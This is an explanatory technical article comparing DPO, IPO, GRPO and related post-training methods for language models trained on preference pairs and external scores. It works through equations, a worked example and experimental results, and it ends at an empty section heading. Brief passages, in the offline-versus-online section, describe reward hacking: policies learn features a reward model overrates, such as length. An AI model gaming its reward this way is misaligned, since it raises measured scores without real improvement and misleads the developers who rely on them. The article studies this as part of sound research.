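# Training language models on pairwise preferences and external scores together

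## Comparisons, scores and how each is used in training

During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then use post-training to teach it to answer questions, write working code and refuse dangerous requests, and for this they need a signal of which responses are good. The signal is often a comparison, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. It can also be a score, which is a number that a fact-checker, a test suite or a written rule assigns to a single response. Many developers have both and want to train one model on them together, but the best-known loss function for comparisons does not take scores as input.

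Pairwise preferences and external scores are both commonly used in post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest edition November 2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates example answers), preference fine-tuning (it learns from human preferences) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (it learns from automatic checks). *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes a similar mix as typical of modern training.

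### Two kinds of feedback

A pairwise preference is an ordinal label that shows which of two responses to the same prompt is better, but not by how much. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A rater marks the polite draft as better, and the training set then holds the prompt, the two responses and the label. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. One of the datasets they used holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of responses and a label.

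An external score is a number that a check outside the preference data gives to a single response. For a computer program, it might be the share of unit tests (small automatic tests of the code) that the program passes. For a factual answer, it might be the share of claims that a fact-checker supports. A maths answer usually gets 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. Rules can also allow more than two scores. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which a response earns 1 point for the correct format and loses 1 otherwise. It then earns 2 points if the answer fully matches the solution, loses 1.5 for a partial mismatch, and loses 2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. A program or model that checks a response against a stated criterion is called a verifier. External scores are cardinal, meaning that their sizes matter and they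 can be compared and added.

Developers train a reward model, usually on preference pairs, to give any response a single number. A training algorithm can use this number in the same way as an external score, but the number summarizes what raters liked. A fact-checker's score is based on evidence that the raters may never have looked at, so the two scores can rank responses differently.

Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography of a scientist, and a model has written four responses. A fact-checker measures the share of claims in each response that are supported, a check passes any response whose share is above 0.8, and a reward model gives each response a learned preference score.

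| Response | Share of claims supported | Check | Learned preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | pass | 0.2 |
| B | 0.90 | pass | 0.6 |
| C | 0.40 | fail | 0.9 |
| D | 0.35 | fail | 0.1 |

Raters like C best although it is mostly wrong, perhaps because it is fluent and confident and includes a good anecdote. A is the most accurate response, but raters rank it third. B is nearly as accurate, and raters like it much more. D is both less accurate and less liked than A, so there is no reason to choose it.

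### The objective that both routes share

Whichever signal a developer has, the usual starting point is the same objective. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a response. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed starting model that the policy has to stay close to, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for the response, from a reward model or from an external check. Training looks for the policy that maximises

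$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is based on the log-ratio, $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is positive for a response that the policy has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy produces, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-reward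 answers.

This problem has an exact solution on paper. To find it, write the KL divergence out as an expected log-ratio, then divide the whole objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Since $\frac{1}{\beta}r$ equals $\log \exp(\frac{1}{\beta}r)$, it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y))$. Over all responses these quantities do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

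$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),$$

and the normalised distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reward, $\beta$ and the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

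For example, suppose the reference model produces only the four responses A to D, each with probability 0.25, and $\beta=0.25$. With the share of supported claims as the reward, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.495, B 0.405, C 0.055 and D 0.045. With the learned preference score as the reward, it gives A 0.043, B 0.215, C 0.713 and D 0.029. The formula is the same in both cases, so the choice of reward determines whether the policy is mostly right or mostly wrong. Raising $\beta$ to 1 weakens the effect of either reward. With the share of supported claims as the reward, A then gets 0.325 and D gets 0.178.

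Nobody can compute this sum over real responses. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama 3, Meta's open model, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about $10^{51}$ different responses of only ten tokens. Training methods therefore have to reach $\pi^*$, or something near it, without calculating $Z(x)$ exactly.

### From the objective to DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by running the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Instead of starting with a reward and finding the best policy, they took a policy and worked out the reward for which it would be the best. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for $r$ gives

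$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt.

The derivation then needs a link between rewards and the labels that raters produce. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. With $r_1$ for the reward of $y_1$ and $r_2$ for the reward of $y_2$,

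$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the learned preference scores in the example are Bradley-Terry rewards, raters choose C over A with probability $\sigma(0.9-0.2)$, or about 67 percent, and C over B with probability about 57 percent.

Now put the expression for the reward into the difference inside $\sigma$:

$$r_1-r_2=\big[\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]-\big[\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)+\beta\log Z(x)\big].$$

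Both responses answer the same prompt, so their $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms are equal and cancel, leaving a difference of two log-ratios that is easy to compute. In the example, under the policy that is best for the preference score, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.262 for C and −0.438 for A. The difference is 0.700, which matches the gap between their scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The cancellation also discards information about the reward, so methods that fit scores directly keep or estimate the partition function $Z(x)$.

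The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and fits it by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the observed labels as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* summarises the core of the method in a few lines of code, which take the log-probabilities of both responses under both models, subtract them, multiply by $\beta$ and apply the logistic loss. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the current log-ratio. The weight is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It grows when the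 policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks once the ranking is right. For a pair such as C and A, the raters' judgment enters only through the label, which decides which response is $y_w$. The fact-checker's scores of 0.40 and 0.95 are not used. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical limitation of DPO, which needs paired data and does not naturally take rewards from automatic metrics.

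DPO can use scores indirectly, by turning them into comparisons. In one of the experiments that introduced the method, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In each pair, the continuation that a sentiment classifier rated more positive became $y_w$. Across a sweep of 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, even when that algorithm had direct access to the classifier's score. Turning the score into comparisons evidently did little harm there, but the case was favourable, with a small model, a single smooth score and no human raters disagreeing with it.

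### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

The other way to optimize the objective uses the score directly. The policy writes a response, something scores it, and the update makes the response more or less likely depending on how its score compares with a baseline. The baseline is needed because a score of 0.6 can be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The advantage is how much better the response scored than the baseline. In the simplest version, each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. This makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger update the further the advantage is from zero.

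Large steps in this direction can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that DPO set out to replace, limits them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternated between sampling from the current policy and making several updates on the samples. They tracked the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and old probabilities of each action, which in a language model is a token, and maximised

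$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once that probability is 20 percent higher than at the start of the round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training with this clipping averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for training without clipping or a penalty.

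PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict future reward. In language model training, the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

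Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and lets the responses serve as one another's baseline. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses. A reward model or a verifier scores them, giving $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

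Every token in the response receives this same advantage, and a clipped update like PPO's follows. For the four biographies the mean factual score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.276 (dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the formula). The advantages depend entirely on which number goes in:

| Response | Advantage from share supported | Advantage from pass/fail check | Advantage from preference score |
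|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | 1.00 | −0.78 |
| B | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| C | −0.91 | −1.00 | 1.41 |
| D | −1.09 | −1.00 | −1.09 |

Training on the factual score reinforces A and B and suppresses C. Training on the preference score reinforces C most and suppresses A, the most accurate of the four responses. B is the only response that all three signals reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the units, so a fact-checker that reported percentages instead of shares would produce the same advantages. Some developers subtract only the mean, as in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which would give A an advantage of 0.30 instead of 1.09. Under either formula, if every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

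*DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 responses per question, with the KL penalty placed directly in the loss at a coefficient of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations now remove this penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. The objective then has no term that holds the policy near its starting point, and the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes the policy that training moves toward.

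Recent projects use the two routes in different proportions. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a GRPO variant and programmatic checks alone. Every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the developers saw no reason to train a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes five GRPO stages against a reward model on about 169,000 prompts, followed by one DPO stage on about 1,000 preference pairs with $\beta=0.1$.

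### Offline and online training

DPO and GRPO also tend to differ in where their responses come from, which is easy to confuse with the difference between comparisons and scores. GRPO is online by design, meaning that it samples new responses from the current policy and scores them during training. DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that it trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs collected once, even after the policy's own responses have changed.

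A fixed set of comparisons may leave out important responses. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. Any policy that gives the first answer some probability and the second none minimises the DPO loss. Such a policy can give the remaining probability to the third answer, which no rater has seen. The original objective rules this out, because giving probability to something the reference model never produces makes the KL divergence infinite. The derivation of DPO is exact, but minimising its loss on limited data may not produce the policy that optimises the original objective.

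Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much it matters whether training responses come from the current policy. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they varied how often the model generating the responses received the policy's latest weights: never (offline), every 5, 10 or 100 steps (semi-online), or every step (online). For maths, a verifier marked each answer right or wrong, and DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer drawn at random. For chat prompts, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest against the lowest. GRPO used the scores directly. On Math500, a maths benchmark, the starting model got 47.4 percent, offline DPO 53.7, online DPO 58.7 and GRPO 58.1. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses, offline DPO won 53.2 percent of comparisons, online DPO 83.1 and GRPO 75.2. Updating the generating model only every 10 steps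 did nearly as well as updating it every step.

Fresh responses mattered far more in these experiments than the choice between pairs and raw scores. This is good evidence that the pairwise loss is not to blame for every weakness of offline DPO. It is weaker evidence about a case like the four biographies, because each prompt in the experiments had only one signal, either the verifier or the reward model, so two signals could never disagree.

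Offline training sometimes works better than online training. *CroCo* (2026) reports that, for EuroLLM-9B on Danish-language tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which a separate reward model scores each new batch and the policy gradually learns to produce more of the features that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, which raises the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set, so the policy cannot find the reward model's errors by trying new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a milder form of reward hacking in their chat experiments, where responses grew longer over online training because the reward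 model favoured length. They corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

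## What a pairwise loss leaves out

In the DPO loss, the log-probabilities come from the two models and the developer sets $\beta$ in advance, so an external score can affect the loss only by determining which response is labeled $y_w$. A developer can therefore use external scores with DPO by converting them into comparisons, but the conversion discards information that some tasks need.

### Why adding the score to the loss does not work

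Training does not change if we subtract a multiple of the score from the loss so that a more accurate response gives a lower loss. Response A's score is 0.95 whatever the policy's parameters are, so its derivative with respect to those parameters is zero. Gradient descent updates the parameters using the derivative of the loss, so it makes the same updates as before.

What does depend on the parameters is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The difficulty here is that text consists of discrete tokens. A small change to a parameter shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the sampled text either stays the same or jumps to a different token, so no derivative can pass from the fact-checker's score back through the text. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason why developers typically optimize the shared objective with reinforcement learning, which relies on an identity.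 With $s(x,y)$ for the external score,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\big]=\sum_y s(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second step uses the fact that $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The derivative now applies only to the policy's log-probability, which is easy to compute. The score is a multiplier, so it can come from a test suite, a rule or a person. The estimate needs responses sampled from the current policy, with a score for each. Fixed pairs do not provide these, because their responses came from another model or an earlier version of the policy. A developer can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that generated it, but the weights become erratic once the two models differ much.

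### Size and level

Suppose a developer builds pairs from the fact-checker's scores for the four biographies. A beats B by 0.05 and C by 0.55, and both results become the same label, "A is better". When training starts, both pairs have the same gradient weight of one half. The weights diverge later, but only because the policy's log-ratios change. A gap of 0.05 is one claim in twenty, which could easily be the fact-checker's mistake, yet it counts as much as the difference between a mostly right biography and a mostly wrong one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, point out that hard labels in general record neither how strong a preference is nor whether two responses are nearly equal.

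Human labels preserve some information about the size of the gap between two responses because people disagree. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, 67 percent of them choose C over A and 57 percent choose C over B, so with enough labels a developer can tell which gap is larger. A fact-checker that always gives the same response the same score ranks A above both B and C every time, so its labels don't show the size of either gap, however many a developer collects.

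Comparisons also leave out the level of the scores. A beats B by 0.05, and C beats D by 0.05, so the two good biographies produce the same kind of data as the two bad ones. Recording the size of each gap would not distinguish the pairs either. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy. In principle, then, the level does not matter. The policy divides a total probability of one among its responses to a prompt, and the rewards affect the best division only through their differences.

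The level starts to matter when the data contain only a few of the possible responses, as they always do in practice. Whether the policy should write more biographies like A and B depends on how they compare with everything else it could write, which a single pair does not show. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* in which the winning responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and the losing ones 6, while the model in training usually scores 9. Making the winners more likely could then make the model worse. This case is realistic, since about 80 percent of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models rated below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers.

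To test whether the level matters, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two losses that fix the direction in which each answer's probability moves. APO-zero raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. APO-down lowers both, the loser more. The training data were one set of pairs from UltraFeedback, where the winners were mostly worse than the model's own answers, and another in which GPT-4-turbo had improved the model's answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at the best checkpoint on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

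| Winning responses | Benchmark version | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly worse than the model | June 2024 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Mostly worse than the model | August 2024 | 4.30 | 4.65 | 4.80 |
| Improved by GPT-4-turbo | June 2024 | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| Improved by GPT-4-turbo | August 2024 | 5.05 | 5.95 | −1.20 |

Whether it was better to raise or lower the winners' probability depended on their quality, as the argument predicts, and lowering the probability of good winners was clearly harmful. The advantage over plain DPO is less certain, since it shrank to less than one point on the August version. With an external score, a developer could tell whether a pair's winner is good, which the preference label doesn't show.

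### Certainty

A check that always returns the same result creates a further problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats C is $\sigma(r_A-r_C)$, which is below one for any finite gap. If A wins every time, only an infinite gap fits the data exactly. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted gap equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the true chance that A wins. This is infinite when $p=1$. The gradient weight on the pair shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.27 when $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios is 1 to 0.007 when it is 5, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap.

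*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that an infinite reward gap between A and C makes the KL penalty ineffective. In the formula for the best policy, the probability of C relative to A contains the factor $\exp(-(r_A-r_C)/\beta)$, which is zero for every value of $\beta$ when the gap is infinite. The policy then never produces C, even if a developer raises $\beta$ to keep the policy near the reference model.

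Human preferences can cause the same failure when labels are scarce. If 80 percent of raters would prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and the data then look unanimous. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model, which DPO does not do, gives some accidental protection because developers regularise the model and its rewards stay finite.

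They trace the problem to the quantity that both methods maximise when the Bradley-Terry model holds, which is the log-odds of winning. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising the chance of winning from 99 to 99.9 percent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 91 percent. Identity preference optimization (IPO), their alternative, maximises the chance of winning itself, which cannot exceed one. With the log-ratio $h_\pi$ as before, its loss is

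$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The IPO loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios equals $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, and a larger difference increases it. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one of them always wins, DPO drives the winner's probability to 1 for every $\beta$. IPO gives it 0.62 when $\beta=1$ and 0.88 when $\beta=0.25$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference between DPO and IPO by training small policies with three or four possible actions, but did not test it on language models.

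IPO solves the problem of certainty, but it still doesn't use the size of the score differences. The pairs A over B and A over C have the same target gap, although the fact-checker's scores differ by 0.05 in one pair and 0.55 in the other.

### Coverage

A fact-checker can score any response, including ones that no rater has read, but training on fixed pairs wastes this ability. If the dataset contains only the comparison between C and D, the loss contains only their log-ratios. The scores of A and B do not affect it, even though A and B are far more accurate than C and D.

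Like DPO in the earlier three-answer example, IPO leaves the probability of a response outside the pairs undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this with a reference model that gives three responses equal probability and data that compare only the first two. If the first always wins and $\beta=1$, the loss is minimized whenever the first is about 1.65 times as likely as the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.495, 0.300 and 0.205 minimizes it, and so does one with 0.033, 0.020 and 0.947.

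Online DPO eases this limit because a verifier or reward model ranks new responses from the current policy, but the loss still uses only the ranking, not the scores themselves.

### Several criteria

Raters prefer C to A, but the fact-checker ranks A above C. A single label can record only one of these preferences. Including the pair twice, once with each label, adds two equally weighted loss terms that push in opposite directions. Their sum is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is zero, so training keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the two responses instead of producing a compromise between the two criteria.

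The two criteria agree only that D is the worst of the four biographies. They disagree about every pair among A, B and C, so labels from both sources, counted equally, leave these three tied. Averaging the factual and preference scores instead puts B first at 0.75, followed by C at 0.65, A at 0.575 and D at 0.225. B stays first for any weight on the factual score between about 38 and 89 percent. This assumes that a developer can put the two scores on comparable scales, which is a separate problem, but the rankings alone do not identify B as a good compromise. Sun and colleagues call the limitation structural, since in general no single number can reproduce the ranking of the responses on every criterion, and impossibility theorems limit what any method can learn from rankings alone.

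Labels that mix several judgments may not fit any reward. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer P to Q, 70 percent prefer Q to R, and 70 percent prefer P to R. The ranking is consistent, but the Bradley-Terry model requires the third figure to be 84 percent given the first two. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model does not remove this kind of error, because any set of rewards forces the log-odds around a triangle of responses to sum to zero.

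Labels also do not show which criterion decided a comparison. Two responses can differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout, and a model can reduce the loss by learning any of these differences. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared two datasets in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred responses. In one, it made small improvements to an answer from the model being trained, and in the other it wrote a new answer. With DPO, training on the small improvements raised the best checkpoint's score on the June version of MixEval-Hard by 0.55 points, while training on the new answers lowered it by 5.00. On the August version, the score rose by 5.05 and fell by 3.10, respectively. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred responses in both datasets, so the likely cause of the losses is the many irrelevant differences between each new answer and the response it was paired with. A factual score avoids this ambiguity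 because it measures a stated criterion.

### How both probabilities can fall

DPO is meant to make good responses more likely, but its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues list three ways to widen that difference: raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, raise both but the winner's more, or lower both but the loser's more. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.25. The winner becomes ten times as likely as the loser whether they move to 0.45 and 0.045 or to 0.10 and 0.01, so the loss is the same. In the second case, though, responses outside the pair have 89 percent of the probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls the loss's failure to determine the probabilities themselves likelihood underdetermination.

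In practice, the winner's probability often falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and showed that it can happen even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Replacing DPO with IPO in the one-token experiments gave similar results.

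They explain this displacement geometrically. A language model represents each token as a vector, and one step of DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtraction removes the common part and leaves a vector that may point towards "Yes". Pairs of similar responses are therefore the most likely to cause displacement, and removing them from the data protected the refusal rate better than adding a supervised term that rewards the winner directly. Converting external scores into preferences can easily create such pairs, for example two programs that differ by one character, of which only one passes its tests.

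Other work attributes the fall in probability partly to the loss itself. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also fits a different objective, which penalizes departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective cuts the probability of every response in the data to at most 37 percent of its original value. Guo and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that the ambiguity comes from applying DPO's implicit penalty only to labelled pairs. The loss therefore allows the probability of responses in the data to fall, while the model's internal geometry influences which other responses gain probability.

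Pipano and colleagues also measured how displacement develops as Llama-3-8B-Instruct trains for four passes on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the winning summaries that became less likely during the first pass, 99.63 percent became less likely still in every later pass. The trained model's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8 percent after one pass to 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four. The fact that the two declines happened together does not prove that one caused the other, but a modified loss that reduced displacement kept the win rate at about 51 percent throughout.

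*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of winners and losers both fall on test data as well. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in vision-language models, where the winner's implicit reward rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the loser's dropped to −25, so most of the gap came from suppressing the loser. Adding a supervised term can keep the winner's implicit reward stable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used such a term, the winner's reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the loser's fell to −14.2, although the study did not run the same training without the term.

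Displacement is a particular concern for tasks with external checks. A chat prompt has many acceptable answers, so probability that moves away from the winner may go to an equally good one. In maths, most of the alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this to explain earlier findings that DPO tends to weaken maths and reasoning. Offline DPO improved maths accuracy in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, however, so the harm is not inevitable. A developer with a verifier can measure whether the policy's correct answers are becoming rarer, which can't be seen from the DPO loss.

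### What conversion costs in practice

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compares training on scores converted to preference pairs with training on the scores themselves. The main coding experiment used LeetCode problems, with the share of tests passed as the score. The starting model passed 20.9 percent of tests on average. DPO, trained on pairs ranked by this score, reached 30.2 percent, and QRPO, the paper's own method, reached 32.7 percent. QRPO fits each response separately, using the response's rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, and so keeps information about level. DPO achieved about four fifths of QRPO's improvement on this task.

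The comparison also included REBEL, which trains on the difference between two scores and so keeps the size of the gap but not how high or low the scores are. It reached 26.1 percent, less than DPO. Keeping the size of the gap is evidently not enough to make a method better than DPO, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the value of each kind of information.

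The effect of converting scores to preferences varied more in chat, where the scores came from a reward model and the results were measured on AlpacaEval with a correction for length. Across two starting models and two datasets, QRPO's advantage over DPO ranged from none to 10.4 percentage points. The reward model had been trained not to favour long answers, yet the policy trained with DPO on its rankings still showed a clear association between length and implicit reward, while the policies trained with QRPO and REBEL on its numerical scores did not. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that the reward model's correction for length is present in the scores but is lost when they are converted to binary labels.

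## What has been proved about learning from comparisons alone

Converting scores into pairs did relatively little harm in the coding experiment of Matrenok and colleagues. Two papers prove that the harm from using only comparisons can be much larger, and that more data or a better algorithm would not always prevent it. A third paper proves that learning a complete ranking of responses takes very many comparisons. The main objection to the impossibility proofs is that human choices are noisy, and that the amount of noise shows how strong a preference is.

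### One large gain against two small ones

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models. Model M corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement the developer values at 100. Model N improves the style of two other answers, and the developer values each improvement at 0.2. M is the better choice because 100 is more than 0.4, but a comparison dataset contains one win for M and two for N.

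The proof that no algorithm can always avoid this mistake needs only two prompts. Model M gives the better answer to one prompt and model N to the other. Suppose a hospital and a magazine agree on which answer is better in each case. The hospital values M's improvement at 100 and N's at 0.2, while the magazine values them at 0.2 and 100, so the hospital should choose M and the magazine should choose N. But their comparison datasets are identical, so an algorithm that uses nothing else gives both the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More labels would not help, because the hospital and the magazine would label every new pair the same way.

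The argument assumes that training cannot produce a model that gives the better answer to both prompts. If it could, the labels would be enough to identify that model. In practice, the KL penalty and the network's limited capacity can force a trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27 percent had a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. Training therefore fitted some examples better and others worse, although a higher loss on a pair does not always mean a worse response.

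The proof also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask raters whether correcting the medical error matters more than improving the style. The answer is still ordinal, but it contains the missing information. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength determines the rewards up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

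An external score supplies this information only if its units mean the same thing on every prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change which model is best, but Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying them by a constant can. GRPO rescales rewards in this way when it divides by the standard deviation, so two responses that score 0.95 and 0.90 receive advantages of 1 and −1, the same as two that score 0.95 and 0.05. Subtracting only the mean avoids this problem. Even then, the units may be wrong for the developer's purpose, since one false claim about a drug dose can matter more than ten false claims about a film.

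### Routing queries to circuits

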